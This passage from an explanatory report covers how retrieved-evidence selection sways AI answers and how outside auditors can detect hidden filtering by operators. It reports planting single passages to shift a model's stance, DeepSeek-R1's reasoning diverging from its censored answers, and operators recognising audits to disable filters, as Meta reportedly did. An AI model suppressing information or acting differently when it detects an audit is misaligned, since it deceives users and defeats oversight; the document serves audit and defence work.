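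Researchers can use contested issues to test selection with real arguments on both sides. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) took 517 arguments in favour and 498 against, on 107 issues, from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website covering American controversies from gun control to whether golf is a sport. Five models answered questions on all 107 issues: Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two sizes of Llama 3.1. To save money, the researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini on only ten issues, chosen because the first five models strongly disagreed about them.

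The models had to choose one of two positions after reading no arguments, equal numbers from each side, three from one side and one from the other, or arguments from one side only. Each condition used six neutrally worded prompts, each run 15 times with the arguments in random order. On average, the answers moved towards the side with more arguments, and moved further as that side's share grew. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers on whether to take down historic statues are a clear example.

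| Arguments in the prompt | Answers in favour of taking statues down |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Only in favour | 100% |
| Three in favour, one against | 93% |
| One in favour, three against | About 41% |
| Only against | About 3% |

A single dissenting argument sometimes had a large effect. When Llama 3.1 405B saw only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, it took the critical position every time. Adding one argument in favour reduced this to 6.7% of the time. For eight of the nine models, a single argument moved the answers by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue. This is encouraging for an operator who wants to counter a one-sided set of evidence, but it would also help anyone who manages to plant a single passage.

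Every model given the full test had issues on which even one-sided arguments did not change its answers. In four models, arguments sometimes moved answers in the opposite direction. For example, arguments against a TikTok ban moved Llama 3.1 8B towards the ban by 12.2%. Claude Opus 4 had the most such cases, 26, with an average effect of 3.0%, but these are partly an artefact of its refusals. Without arguments, it declined to take a position on gun control 83% of the time. Its refusals on contested issues disappeared once the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones. An operator who relies on a model refusing to take political sides may therefore lose that protection by adding search.

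The benchmark's overall scores, which range from 5.2 to 10.6 out of 100, understate how easily the models were swayed. A change counts only if it reverses the majority answer, and reversals under balanced arguments get the most weight. A model that reversed a unanimous answer whenever the other side had more arguments, and at no other time, would score only 33. The individual shifts are more informative than the overall scores.

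The test also made the model choose between two positions, while a real chatbot can describe both. A large shift is not necessarily a mistake, since most of the questions are matters of opinion. Triedman and Shmatikov do not judge whether models should be more or less open to arguments.

### When finding nothing justifies "no"

Missing evidence causes a different problem when the question is whether something exists. Suppose a user asks whether any CCR8 trial has stopped because of side effects, and none of the five retrieved passages mentions one. The model can report that these passages don't mention a stopped trial, but it cannot yet conclude that there was none.

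Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, define when it could. Let *S*(*q*) be everything the question asks about, and *S*(*E*) everything the evidence covers. If *E* contains no positive support, "no" is justified only when

*E* is complete for *S*(*E*), and *S*(*q*) ⊆ *S*(*E*)

The second condition means that the evidence must cover the question's entire scope. A complete list of American trials satisfies the first condition but cannot rule out a stopped trial in Japan. If either condition fails, the right answer is "unknown".

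Their benchmark, CROWN-QA, tests this by keeping the question and facts the same and changing only the stated coverage. In one example, the question is whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and none of the listed titles contains the phrase. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is "no". If it shows the top 20 search results, or covers only the main track, the answer is "unknown".

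Three models answered 2,500 such pairs of synthetic questions. The table compares their default performance with their performance when the prompt included an explanation of the rule and an instruction to reason step by step.

| Model | Prompt | Wrongly said "no" | Wrongly said "unknown" | Both questions in a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Default | 37.2% | 21.6% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Rule and reasoning | 27.9% | 4.4% | 68.1% |
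| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Default | 40.8% | 11.8% | 47.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rule and reasoning | 12.4% | 7.8% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Default | 76.0% | 0.9% | 23.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Rule and reasoning | 24.8% | 4.9% | 70.9% |

The remaining errors were concentrated in cases where the type of source implied incomplete coverage but the text did not state it. Even with the rule and reasoning, the models correctly answered "unknown" in only 7% to 22% of these cases. On real lists of conference papers with some titles removed, the figures were 67% for Qwen, 28% for Haiku and 3% for Gemma. Telling the models to prefer "unknown" when in doubt mostly replaced wrong "no" answers with wrong "unknown" answers. For Qwen, the former fell to 13.0%, but the latter rose to 30.6%.

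These are small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better. But no model can infer coverage that nobody has described, and an ordinary search returns only the closest passages. The prompt should therefore state the scope, for example "the five closest matches from an index of American trials". The system should allow a flat "no" only when the source is known to be complete for the question. The stated scope must also be accurate, and showing that to outsiders requires a certificate of coverage.

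### Noticing what someone left out

Models can have trouble spotting omissions even when given the original text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines missing, and asked them to list the missing lines. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2 out of 100. F1 rewards finding the missing lines and penalises listing lines that are still there. Three of the models also looked for inserted lines, and scored at least 86 on both kinds of text tested.

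Marking each gap with a placeholder improved the scores by 35.7% on average. Fu and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism, which lets a model relate parts of its input to each other, has nothing to attend to where text is missing.

A newer model has largely solved the simpler parts of this benchmark. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reports a rerun, listed under Claude 4 Sonnet, that scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences, compared with 2025 bests of 87.3 and 96.0. On changes to computer code, the rerun scored 23.4 or 44.7, depending on the test's implementation, compared with a previous best of 40.0. The leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* does not include the rerun, and its top four models are from the original test.

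Missing evidence is harder to detect in retrieval because the model has no complete copy to compare with. Medical notes are a closer comparison because a good note is much shorter than the conversation it summarises, so a missing fact leaves no obvious gap. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave models the transcript of a consultation and a note with a single error. Across eight ways of asking for a judgement, the models scored the flawed note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, compared with 50% for guessing.

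Rewording the instructions or taking a vote did not make the model usable for detecting omissions. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of correct notes. Doctors in an earlier study caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the difficulty seems to be specific to models.

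*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found the same asymmetry when Qwen2.5 models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. The models caught 71% to 86% of wrong additions but only 10% to 38% of omissions. The largest model caught 38% of omissions, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for every correct list.

An operator can use the listing method before the model answers. For questions about drugs, someone who knows the subject could list what the evidence should cover, such as benefits, side effects, stopped trials and funding. The system would then check the evidence for each item and search again for anything missing. This cannot reveal an omission nobody thought to look for, but it is better than asking a model whether the evidence seems complete.

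### Mentioning a conflict without acting on it

The model's advice may be no better even when it sees the unfavourable study and mentions it in the answer. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, using four-turn conversations on subjects such as health and finance. The system retrieved more documents at each turn, some of them misleading, and kept the earlier ones in the model's context. The researchers asked the model to reconcile the conflicting evidence in the third turn and to make a recommendation in the fourth.

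Of the four main models, Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged contradictions most often (51%) and Mistral-7B least often (12%). But human reviewers rated 15% of Qwen2.5-7B's recommendations as dangerous, compared with 6% of Mistral-7B's. Within each of the four models, acknowledging contradictions changed the rate of dangerous recommendations by about two percentage points at most.

Changing the prompt made the models acknowledge conflicts much more often, but did not make them consistently safer. A prompt that allowed Qwen2.5-7B to express uncertainty cut its dangerous recommendations from 15% to 8%, while none of the prompts helped Llama-3-8B. Changing the documents sometimes worked better. A rule that favored keeping clean documents reduced the rate of dangerous recommendations by 29% for Llama-3-8B and 17% for Qwen2.5-7B, according to an automated grader.

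The models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters in the main tests and up to 32 billion in others. Among the Qwen2.5 models' answers that acknowledged the conflict, the share that still gave dangerous advice rose from 33% for the smallest model to 91% for the largest, although the human reviewers had only a few such answers to judge. This trend can't be assumed to hold for current frontier models, since GPT-4o gave dangerous advice in at most 0.5% of cases under normal instructions, even according to an automated grader that greatly overestimated danger. Evaluations should grade the recommendation itself and give no credit for a caveat that doesn't affect it.

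Models also ignore good evidence, partly because they don't read it. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on 225 facts that had changed since their training. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was asked to check whether Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal, five months after someone else had taken over. It ran one search, received 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing an old page on PayPal's site.

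When Luna searched the web with its normal search tool, it answered from the short excerpts in the results, without opening a page, 54% of the time. In a controlled test of Luna and six open-weight configurations, 6.4% of such answers were out of date, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Some of this gap may reflect differences between the questions, but a further test supports the explanation that models give outdated answers because they haven't read the right page. Gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the researchers put the page in its prompt.

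The smaller qwen3-8b still accepted eight of 49 outdated claims when given the page, compared with 16 without it. Walters and colleagues looked at how strongly three models favoured the old and new answers at successive stages of processing. In the failures, the page raised the new answer's score but did not lower the old answer's score enough. They did not intervene in the models, so this pattern does not establish the cause.

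These failures do not necessarily contradict the earlier evidence that models defer too much to their prompts. A short excerpt is weaker evidence than a full page, and a model may be particularly resistant to changing its answer about a fact that appeared often in its training data. In the controlled test, 86% to 95% of answers to plain questions were also correct. When a source has no effect, an operator can check whether the model opened the page, since appearing in a list of results is not enough.

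### Why a sufficiency check passes one-sided evidence

Many systems could benefit from checking whether the passages contain enough information before the model answers. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40% to 99% of the questions with insufficient evidence. In an earlier study they cite, wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no documents to 66.1% with insufficient ones.

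Their alternative, RINSE, scores the evidence before the model writes anything. It checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage gives an answer, and whether a small language model rates the whole set as sufficient. Given one sufficient and one insufficient set, RINSE ranked the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model.

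Such a check can catch a passage that names a drug but gives no trial results. It cannot catch cherry-picking, because its score depends only on the question and the evidence set:

sufficiency = *f*(*q*, *E*)

In the drug example, *q* and *E* are the same in all three rows of the table, so any *f* that takes only these inputs gives every row the same score, although the sound belief is 84% in one row and 4% in another. Three clear, favourable studies contain an answer to "Does the drug work?", so the check passes them.

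Checks that look for contradictions have the same limit. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, classify an answer as supported, refuted or insufficiently supported, but a study can refute the answer only if the search has retrieved it. Their score could even reward an operator for removing it:

score = *P*(supported) − *β* × uncertainty

The uncertainty term grows when passages disagree, and *β* sets its weight. Penalising disagreement makes sense when nobody has selected the evidence to favour a conclusion, because conflicting evidence is a good reason to hesitate. But someone who can remove passages can exploit the penalty, since dropping the one unfavourable study from a mixed set would normally lower the uncertainty and raise the score.

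An operator can partly fix this by changing the question the check receives. Three favourable studies alone are not enough to answer "How many studies of this drug exist, and what did the unfavourable ones find?" A selector could still pass the revised check by including one weak unfavourable study and a false total, so the operator needs a trustworthy count from another source.

### Where the safeguard belongs

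Retrieval-augmented models are meant to follow the evidence they retrieve, so making them rely on it less in general would be a mistake. In the tests by Walters and colleagues, search raised accuracy on true-or-false claims by 27 to 42 percentage points. A model that disregarded surprising information would keep naming PayPal's former head as the current one, and it would be useless for questions about a hospital's new guidelines or a company's private records.

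A model often cannot tell whether surprising evidence is good or bad. In *RAG-Stress*, strict instructions led models to adopt false answers. These instructions did harm only because the researchers had made the passages false, and they would have been the right choice if the passages had contained genuine corrections.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some of a model's resistance to retrieved evidence. A model that knows a subject well may notice that an evidence set is odd, and this protection requires no extra work to build. But it is weakest for recent, obscure or private information, where people need retrieval most. Triedman and Shmatikov draw a similar conclusion from their results, and call for stronger protection of retrieval and ranking because any argument that reaches the model is likely to influence it.

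The main safeguard therefore belongs in the steps that select the evidence. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) recommends deliberately searching for opposing views, after finding that models favoured repeated, paraphrased evidence over independent sources. It also notes that systems rarely retrieve dissenting views unless forced to. *Socrates-RAG* (2026) describes a more targeted method that identifies an unresolved premise, searches for evidence that would settle it, and uses the result in later queries. The method helped mainly with questions that needed two linked pieces of evidence.

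Extra searches can recover only what the system can reach. If a blocklist excludes the registry that recorded the stopped trial, a query for stopped trials will not find that trial. Protecting against the operator therefore requires that someone else can check the collection and the filters.

Once the model has the right information, it still has to use it. If the system passes on the selection rule and the number of studies, a model with a calculator could work out the 4% in the drug example. Without that information, even a perfect reasoner would have to guess how the studies were chosen.

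### A test with four evidence sets

An operator can measure how much the selection of evidence affects the model's conclusions by asking the same question with different evidence. Live search must be off so that the operator controls what reaches the model.

1. Collect every relevant passage that the testers can find, including those that the operator's filters exclude. Two people label each passage as favouring "yes", "no" or neither, and the collection then stays fixed.
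2. Build four kinds of evidence set: *full*, with all the passages; *balanced*, with equal numbers for each side; *one-sided*, with a version for each side; and *empty*. The balanced and one-sided sets should be similar in length and in types of source, because models prefer some named sources to others.
3. Ask a neutrally worded question in a new session each time. Vary the wording and shuffle the passages between runs.
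4. Record each final answer as "yes", "no", undecided or refused, without giving credit for caveats.
5. Report the shift for each set, and the range between the two one-sided versions.

The formulas are

shift = share of "yes" answers with this set − share of "yes" answers with the full set

range = share of "yes" with only favourable passages − share of "yes" with only unfavourable passages

For Claude 3.5 Haiku on historic statues, the range was about 97 percentage points, close to the maximum. MillStone had no equivalent of the full set, so it cannot show how far the one-sided answers differed from a properly informed answer.

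The full set has to be the reference because a balanced set can also mislead. Suppose three of the ten drug studies were favourable and seven unfavourable. The table shows what a sound reader would believe after taking each set at face value.

| Evidence set | Favourable studies | Unfavourable studies | Belief that the drug works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3 | 7 | 4% |
| Balanced | 3 | 3 | 40% |
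| One-sided, favourable | 3 | 0 | 84% |
| One-sided, unfavourable | 0 | 3 | 11% |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Showing equal numbers of results for and against the drug makes it look ten times as likely to work as the full evidence does. In the table, even a sound reader's estimate moves by 80 points if nobody mentions the selection, so a large shift does not prove bad reasoning. To test the reasoning separately, the operator can add the true statement "These are all the favourable results from ten studies" to the favourable set and ask for a probability. A sound reader would now answer 4%, so an answer that stays near 84% does not account for the selection.

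Repetition matters because models can answer the same question differently each time. When the answers are split about evenly, the difference between two sets of 100 runs has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 30 runs each, the margin is about 25 points, so only large effects will stand out. More runs make the result for one question more precise, but testing how the system behaves in general requires more questions. The report should give the shift for each question as well as the average, because large shifts in opposite directions can cancel out.

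The operator should also run the test with the passages that the live system selects. The shift from the model's answer with the full set to its answer with these passages measures how much the current sources and ranking change the answer, intentionally or not. If the shift is large, the passages just below the cutoff are a good place to look for the cause.

The accuracy of the result depends on how complete the full set is, and that set contains only what the testers found. If the operator assembles it alone from its own index, any document missing from the index will also be missing from the set, and the measured shift could be zero even if that document would have changed the model's conclusions. Someone independent should therefore search for relevant passages elsewhere, and the operator should publish a list of the set's contents with the results so that others can point out what is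 missing.

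## Looking for hidden filtering from the answers alone

Most people who want to check a chatbot's evidence are outsiders, such as journalists, regulators, or publishers whose pages have stopped appearing. They can ask questions and read the answers and citations, but they usually can't see the document collection, the ranking or the filters.

### Why answers alone cannot settle it

Take two systems with the same model and the same search software. The honest one has a collection that lacks a document *d*, perhaps because the publisher blocked its crawler. The other has *d* but removes it before every search. Both end up searching the same documents, so for any question *q* they get the same evidence set *E*′ and give the same answer:

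*a* = *M*(*q*, *E*′)

Models vary their wording at random, but with identical inputs, any given answer is as likely from one system as from the other. Asking more questions doesn't help, because this is true of every question, including follow-ups that depend on earlier answers.

Suppose a test that uses only the answers flags 95% of operators who hide *d*. It would also flag 95% of honest operators whose collections lack *d*, so by Bayes' rule, the answers don't change the auditor's odds that an operator is hiding *d* rather than honestly lacking it.

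A carelessly built filter could leave small signs. If the operator deletes *d* from the search results and doesn't replace it, the model receives four passages instead of five. A hidden document that still counts towards the word weights in keyword search can also slightly change the order of the others. An outsider would rarely notice either effect, and an operator can avoid both by filtering before building the index.

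To get further, the auditor needs an outside reason to expect that a system without hidden filtering would have found the document. Five references can provide one.

| Reference | What a difference can show | Innocent explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| The same system at an earlier date | That something changed, and roughly when | A new model or supplier, a change at the publisher, faulty measurement |
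| Other AI systems, same questions | That the gap is specific to one system | Different suppliers, licences or rankings |
| An ordinary web search | That the page exists and a search engine can reach it | The AI system words its queries and ranks pages differently |
| The same question with another name in it | That the result depends on the name | The web has more to say about one name than the other |
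| A harmless page published by the auditor | That the system treats two otherwise similar pages differently | Luck in indexing, unless the auditor repeats the test |

### Reddit's fall in ChatGPT's citations

The analytics company Promptwatch reported that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from 3.83% to 0.52% in August 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained* reports two separate drops, from just under 4% to about 2.5% on 8 August and then to below 1% on 14 August.

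ChatGPT also began searching differently on 8 August. The proportion of its background queries restricted to a single website jumped from 0.37% to 16.8% in one day, and the number of queries per answer rose from about 1.08 to 1.83. This might explain the first drop, but it does not explain why the share collapsed six days later, because the new search pattern had stayed stable.

The extra queries could have lowered Reddit's share by adding citations of other sites, even if the number of Reddit citations stayed the same. But for this to explain the whole fall, ChatGPT would have had to cite more than seven times as many sources as before.

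Over the same period, Reddit's citations fell by 11% in Google's AI Overviews and 31% in its AI Mode, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). Most of the change was therefore specific to ChatGPT. The old version of Reddit's site began to require a login in July, at least a week before the first drop. The blog post *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model* describes this as a possible but less likely rival explanation.

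Promptwatch could not rule out a fault in its data collection. But a second tracking company, Brandlight, also found that Reddit lost nearly 90% of its share of ChatGPT's citations between 9 and 16 August, so an error by one company is unlikely.

Reddit had not disappeared completely. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT searched one subreddit and took six of the answer's eight citations from it. This is evidence against a block on the whole domain, but Reddit could still have a lower weight in the ranking, or ChatGPT could be instructed to use it only for certain questions.

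The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked for such an instruction but did not find one. OpenAI hides its system prompts, and the most thorough leaked collection that he knew of showed no relevant change. The instruction about Musk and Trump became known because users could read Grok's system prompt.

Asking the chatbot for its reasons would not reliably reveal hidden filtering either. In 2020, Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan compared explanations from a remote system to those of a nightclub bouncer, who can turn someone away for one reason and give another.

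Outsiders therefore knew the size of the fall and the days it happened, but they could not tell whether it was a deliberate demotion or a side effect of new search software. An auditor in this position should report the change and the remaining explanations without calling it suppression.

### How many citations an auditor needs

Reddit's fall was easy to notice because its share had been large. Suppose a source normally receives a share *p* of citations, and an auditor collects *n* new citations without seeing it once. If nothing has changed and each citation is an independent draw, the probability of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor can call the absence significant at the 5% level when

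(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For small shares, this is close to 3 ÷ *p*. The last column of the table is for an auditor who watches 1,000 sources at once. At the 5% level, up to 50 of them could set off false alarms, so the auditor needs a stricter limit of 0.005% per source.

| Usual share of citations | Citations needed for one source | Citations needed when watching 1,000 sources |
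|---|---|---|
| 3.83% (Reddit before the fall) | 77 | 254 |
| 0.52% (Reddit after the fall) | 575 | 1,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,899 |

Most sources are closer to the bottom row. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The four systems cited a fairly narrow set of domains repeatedly and many others very rarely. A filter aimed at a rarely cited source, such as a local newspaper or a small trial registry, would be hard to notice.

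A complete disappearance is also the easiest change to detect. An auditor needs about 500 citations to have an 80% chance of noticing that a 3.83% share has halved. An auditor who finds no Reddit links among 77 citations cannot conclude that ChatGPT has banned Reddit, because if Reddit's share were 0.52%, a sample of that size would contain no Reddit links 67% of the time.

All these figures are too low in practice, because citations are not independent. The citations in one answer come from the same few searches, and often from the same site, as in the answer with six links to one subreddit. Suppose only one question in ten leads to Reddit citations. At about 6.5 citations per answer, 77 citations come from only 12 answers. The chance that none of the 12 questions leads to Reddit is 0.9¹², or 28%, far above the intended 5%. To get down to 5%, the auditor would need 29 different questions,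 or roughly 190 citations.

Repeating a question doesn't solve this. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked two versions of ChatGPT 80 questions, 20 times each. Twenty runs of one question produce about 130 citations, well over 77, but Reddit's absence from them isn't evidence of filtering if the question never led to Reddit anyway.

Repeating a question also shows how much the sources vary between runs. With GPT-5.5 Instant, 44.5% of the pages ChatGPT considered for a question turned up in only one of the 20 runs. On average, two runs shared 29% of their combined pages and 40% of their combined websites. An auditor should therefore count websites rather than exact addresses, and should never infer anything from a page missing from one answer.

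The most efficient approach is to rerun questions that used to produce the source. But the auditor needs several runs of each question from before the suspected change. A source that appeared once by luck will often be missing the next time, so if the auditor chooses questions based on one earlier answer, the source will appear less often even if nothing has changed.

### Baidu and Google

AI systems rarely cite the same sources as each other, so a difference between two systems' citations is weak evidence of filtering. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) took 500 English questions that people had typed into Bing, machine-translated them into Chinese, and submitted both versions to Baidu and Google. They ran the searches from Milan between 20 June and 10 July 2026 and collected 1,998 results.

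Google showed an AI overview for about 97% of the questions in both Chinese and English. Baidu showed one for 82% of the Chinese questions but only 4% of the English ones, so the researchers left Baidu's English results out of their analysis of sources.

| Comparison | Websites cited by either | Websites cited by both | Median similarity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google in Chinese and in English | 5,341 | 179 (3.4%) | 0.791 |
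| Baidu in Chinese and Google in Chinese | 3,183 | 103 (3.2%) | 0.813 |
| Baidu in Chinese and Google in English | 3,095 | 25 (0.8%) | 0.701 |

The last column shows how similar the embeddings of the answers to 331 questions are, with 1 as the maximum. An auditor who compared only the content of the answers could therefore miss an almost complete difference in their sources. Similarity scores are also coarse, so an answer that leaves out a stopped drug trial could score nearly the same as one that mentions it. Li and colleagues warn against reading too much into the contrast. The overlap is calculated across all questions together and gives a site cited once the same weight as one cited hundreds of times, while the similarity compares answers one question at a time.

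Google's Chinese results overlapped with its English results about as little as they did with Baidu's. A change of language alone can therefore produce low overlap, even within one company.

One website supplied 27.1% of Baidu's references, compared with 6.6% for Google's most cited site in Chinese, and most of Baidu's top sources were its own services, such as its encyclopedia. Baidu may favour its own services, but other sites may also block its crawler. Its services may also hold much of the best material, and Google's Chinese overviews cited Baidu's encyclopedia too. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also may not show what users in mainland China see, because Baidu's results may depend on the user's location.

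### Ordinary search and the developer interface

A web search can confirm that a missing page exists, but an AI system will not cite most of the pages an ordinary search finds. Jiang and colleagues collected up to five pages of Google results for each question. These results contained 9.4% of the pages cited by GPT-5.3 Instant and 6.4% of those cited by GPT-5.5 Instant. An auditor who treated every missing Google result as a sign of filtering would flag nearly every answer.

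Ordinary search works better as a control for changes over time. In November 2026, Crowe reported in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers had fallen by up to 90% while the publishers' Google rankings stayed stable. The pages were evidently still online and had not lost their standing everywhere, but a block on OpenAI's crawler, a licensing dispute or a new reranker could still have caused the fall.

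An audit can also go wrong by testing the wrong version of a product. Developers reach models through an API, a software interface that is easier to automate than a chat window. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) ran 401 questions through both ChatGPT's website and OpenAI's API. The two often relied on different sources even when their answers agreed.

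The gap was larger in *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini cited 31 domains through the API in the whole audit, while ChatGPT cited 641 in English alone. An auditor with only the API results might have concluded that hundreds of sites were missing. One reason for the gap is that the API model searched the web for only 50.3% of requests. An auditor should check that a search took place before asking why a source is absent.

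### Paired questions and marked pages

An auditor who suspects that a filter protects a company can ask the same question about that company and a similar one, for example "What safety complaints have people made about this firm?" Suppose the auditor runs 100 such pairs. In 22 pairs, only the answer about the similar company cites a critical source, and in eight, only the answer about the protected company does. The other 70 pairs show no difference. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

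The rival may have a worse record. Running the same pairs through an ordinary search can help check this, because a company with more complaints should also have more critical pages in the results. Even with this check, the difference in answers could come from how the model treats the two names after the search. Comparing pairs also cannot reveal a rule that affects both companies equally, such as a block on a newspaper that criticises both.

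A marked page gives the auditor more control. The auditor publishes a harmless page that defines an invented word, labels the page as a test, and later asks the system what the word means. No other page has the answer and it cannot have been in the model's training data, so a correct reply shows that the system found the page. Germain's article about hot-dog eating worked in much the same way. The page's server log may also show whether an AI company's crawler visited it.

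To test for a filter, the auditor needs pairs of pages that differ in one sensitive feature, such as a neutral sentence that names the operator's owner. Each pair should use its own invented words, and the sensitive page should be on a different site each time. If the plain pages keep appearing in the answers and the sensitive ones don't, a blocked crawler, a missing licence and slow indexing are poor explanations, because they would affect both kinds of page.

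This is probably the strongest evidence an outsider can produce, since the auditor knows that the pages exist and that the crawler may read them. But it reveals only filters that react to the content of new pages, so an operator that blocks one established newspaper would pass. The pages should make no false claims about real people or products, and the auditor should remove them afterwards.

### Pages visited and pages cited

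Some systems disclose more than their citations, so outsiders can see part of the selection. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* used logs from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question. The logs covered 13,929 answers by 11 search-enabled models from March and April 2025. For each answer, the researchers treated every page in the search log as relevant and visited, then subtracted the number of pages cited from that total.

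| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Perplexity Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers with no page visits | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citations | 25% | 92% | 11% |

Even if a system cites every page in its search logs, that is not evidence that it disclosed everything it read. GPT-4o cited almost every page in its logs, which makes it look like the most transparent system, but the researchers concluded the opposite because about 7% of its citations did not appear there. The logs were probably incomplete, and OpenAI seemed to have trimmed them to roughly the pages that the model cited. The missing entries could also be pages that the model remembered from training.

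When the researchers compared models on identical questions, each additional page visited was associated with 0.19 to 0.45 additional citations, depending on the models. They attribute this spread to design choices. The models are old, and the study was about whether publishers get credit for their work, so its figures cannot show whether anyone deliberately suppressed the uncited pages.

More recently, Jiang and colleagues examined the data that ChatGPT's website sends to the user's browser. For GPT-5.5 Instant, these data listed an average of 23.5 main candidate pages per answer, and 6.5 pages counted as cited. Even this partial list lets an auditor distinguish a page that the model passed over from one that was never listed. But the list comes from the operator, and it cannot include a document that a filter removed earlier. Only people with access to the system can see the internal records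 that could show such a removal.

### What visible reasoning can reveal

Output control can leave a trace that evidence control does not. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* compared that reasoning with the answers. The researchers asked R1 to comment in Mandarin on 646 topics from China Digital Times, an archive of material that Chinese authorities have censored.

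R1 returned an error or an empty reply for 12 topics. For another 72 (11.1%), its reasoning contained words from the topic but its final answer contained none of them. The researchers also gave R1's reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated the result as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "objective", "data" and "government" often appeared in these expected answers but not in R1's actual answers. For prompts about specific events, "transparency" was also among the missing words.

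None of the 20 comparison topics unrelated to China produced an empty or off-topic answer. This is only weak evidence of a difference, because if those topics had the same 13% failure rate as the sensitive ones, there would still be a 6% chance of seeing no failures among 20. A separate comparison found a statistically significant difference between the two groups in how many of the topic's words appeared in the answer.

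Filtered evidence would usually leave no such mismatch, because a document that never reaches the model is missing from both the reasoning and the answer. The historical topics in the DeepSeek audit may be an example. About a quarter of them triggered censorship, yet the real and expected answers were consistently similar. The researchers suggest that filtering in the base model or slanted training data could have affected the reasoning as well as the answer. The audit included only 19 historical topics, so this is weak evidence.

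Visible reasoning could still expose a filter in two situations. If the filter is an instruction in the prompt, the model may mention it while reasoning. The model may also remember the missing material from its training. For example, it may recall that a drug trial stopped early, search for evidence of this and find nothing. An auditor can look for such remembered facts by asking the same question with search off and on, and noting which facts disappear when search is on.

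Such a disappearance only justifies further investigation, since search changes answers for many reasons. Encarnación and colleagues found that turning search on lowered accuracy by up to eight percentage points on the safety benchmarks they used. The method also fails for anything that happened after the model's training. Operators can also hide the reasoning or show only a summary.

### When the operator recognises the auditor

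All of these comparisons assume that the auditor gets the same service as everyone else. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta's public ad library. Reuters reported that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, then ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. This made the problem look smaller without filtering scams across the whole service.

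A chatbot operator could similarly switch off a filter for questions that look like an audit. Audits are often easy to recognise because they repeat the same questions many times or use a published list. Heavy use can also change the service even when the operator doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Two of Jiang and colleagues' sessions switched to a different model without notice, after 14 and 16 runs.

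An operator may need to change very few answers to mislead an audit. Godinot and colleagues consider an audit that checks whether a system gives two groups favourable decisions at the same rate. With 400 questions split evenly between the groups, changing two answers hides a difference of one percentage point.

One defence is to include questions for which the auditor already knows the system's normal answer, perhaps from an ordinary user's account. If the operator changes *m* of the *n* answers and the auditor has included *c* such checks, then

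*P*(detected) = 1 − (1 − *r* × *m*/*n*)ᶜ

where *r* is the probability that the operator fails to recognise a check. With 20 unrecognised checks among 400 questions, the auditor has only a 10% chance of catching an operator that changes two answers, but an 88% chance if it changes 40. If the operator recognises half of the checks, the second figure falls to 64%.

Godinot and colleagues therefore make the operator answer many more questions than the audit needs, then use cryptography to let the auditor read a chosen subset without the operator learning which one. An operator that wants to fake the result has to falsify answers across the larger set, which makes it more likely to contradict a known answer.

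The method needs a regulator that can compel the operator to take part, and its basic version covers yes-or-no decisions. It would be harder to apply to retrieval, where the same question often produces different citations. Each check would need many runs, because a mismatch with one earlier answer would not prove filtering.

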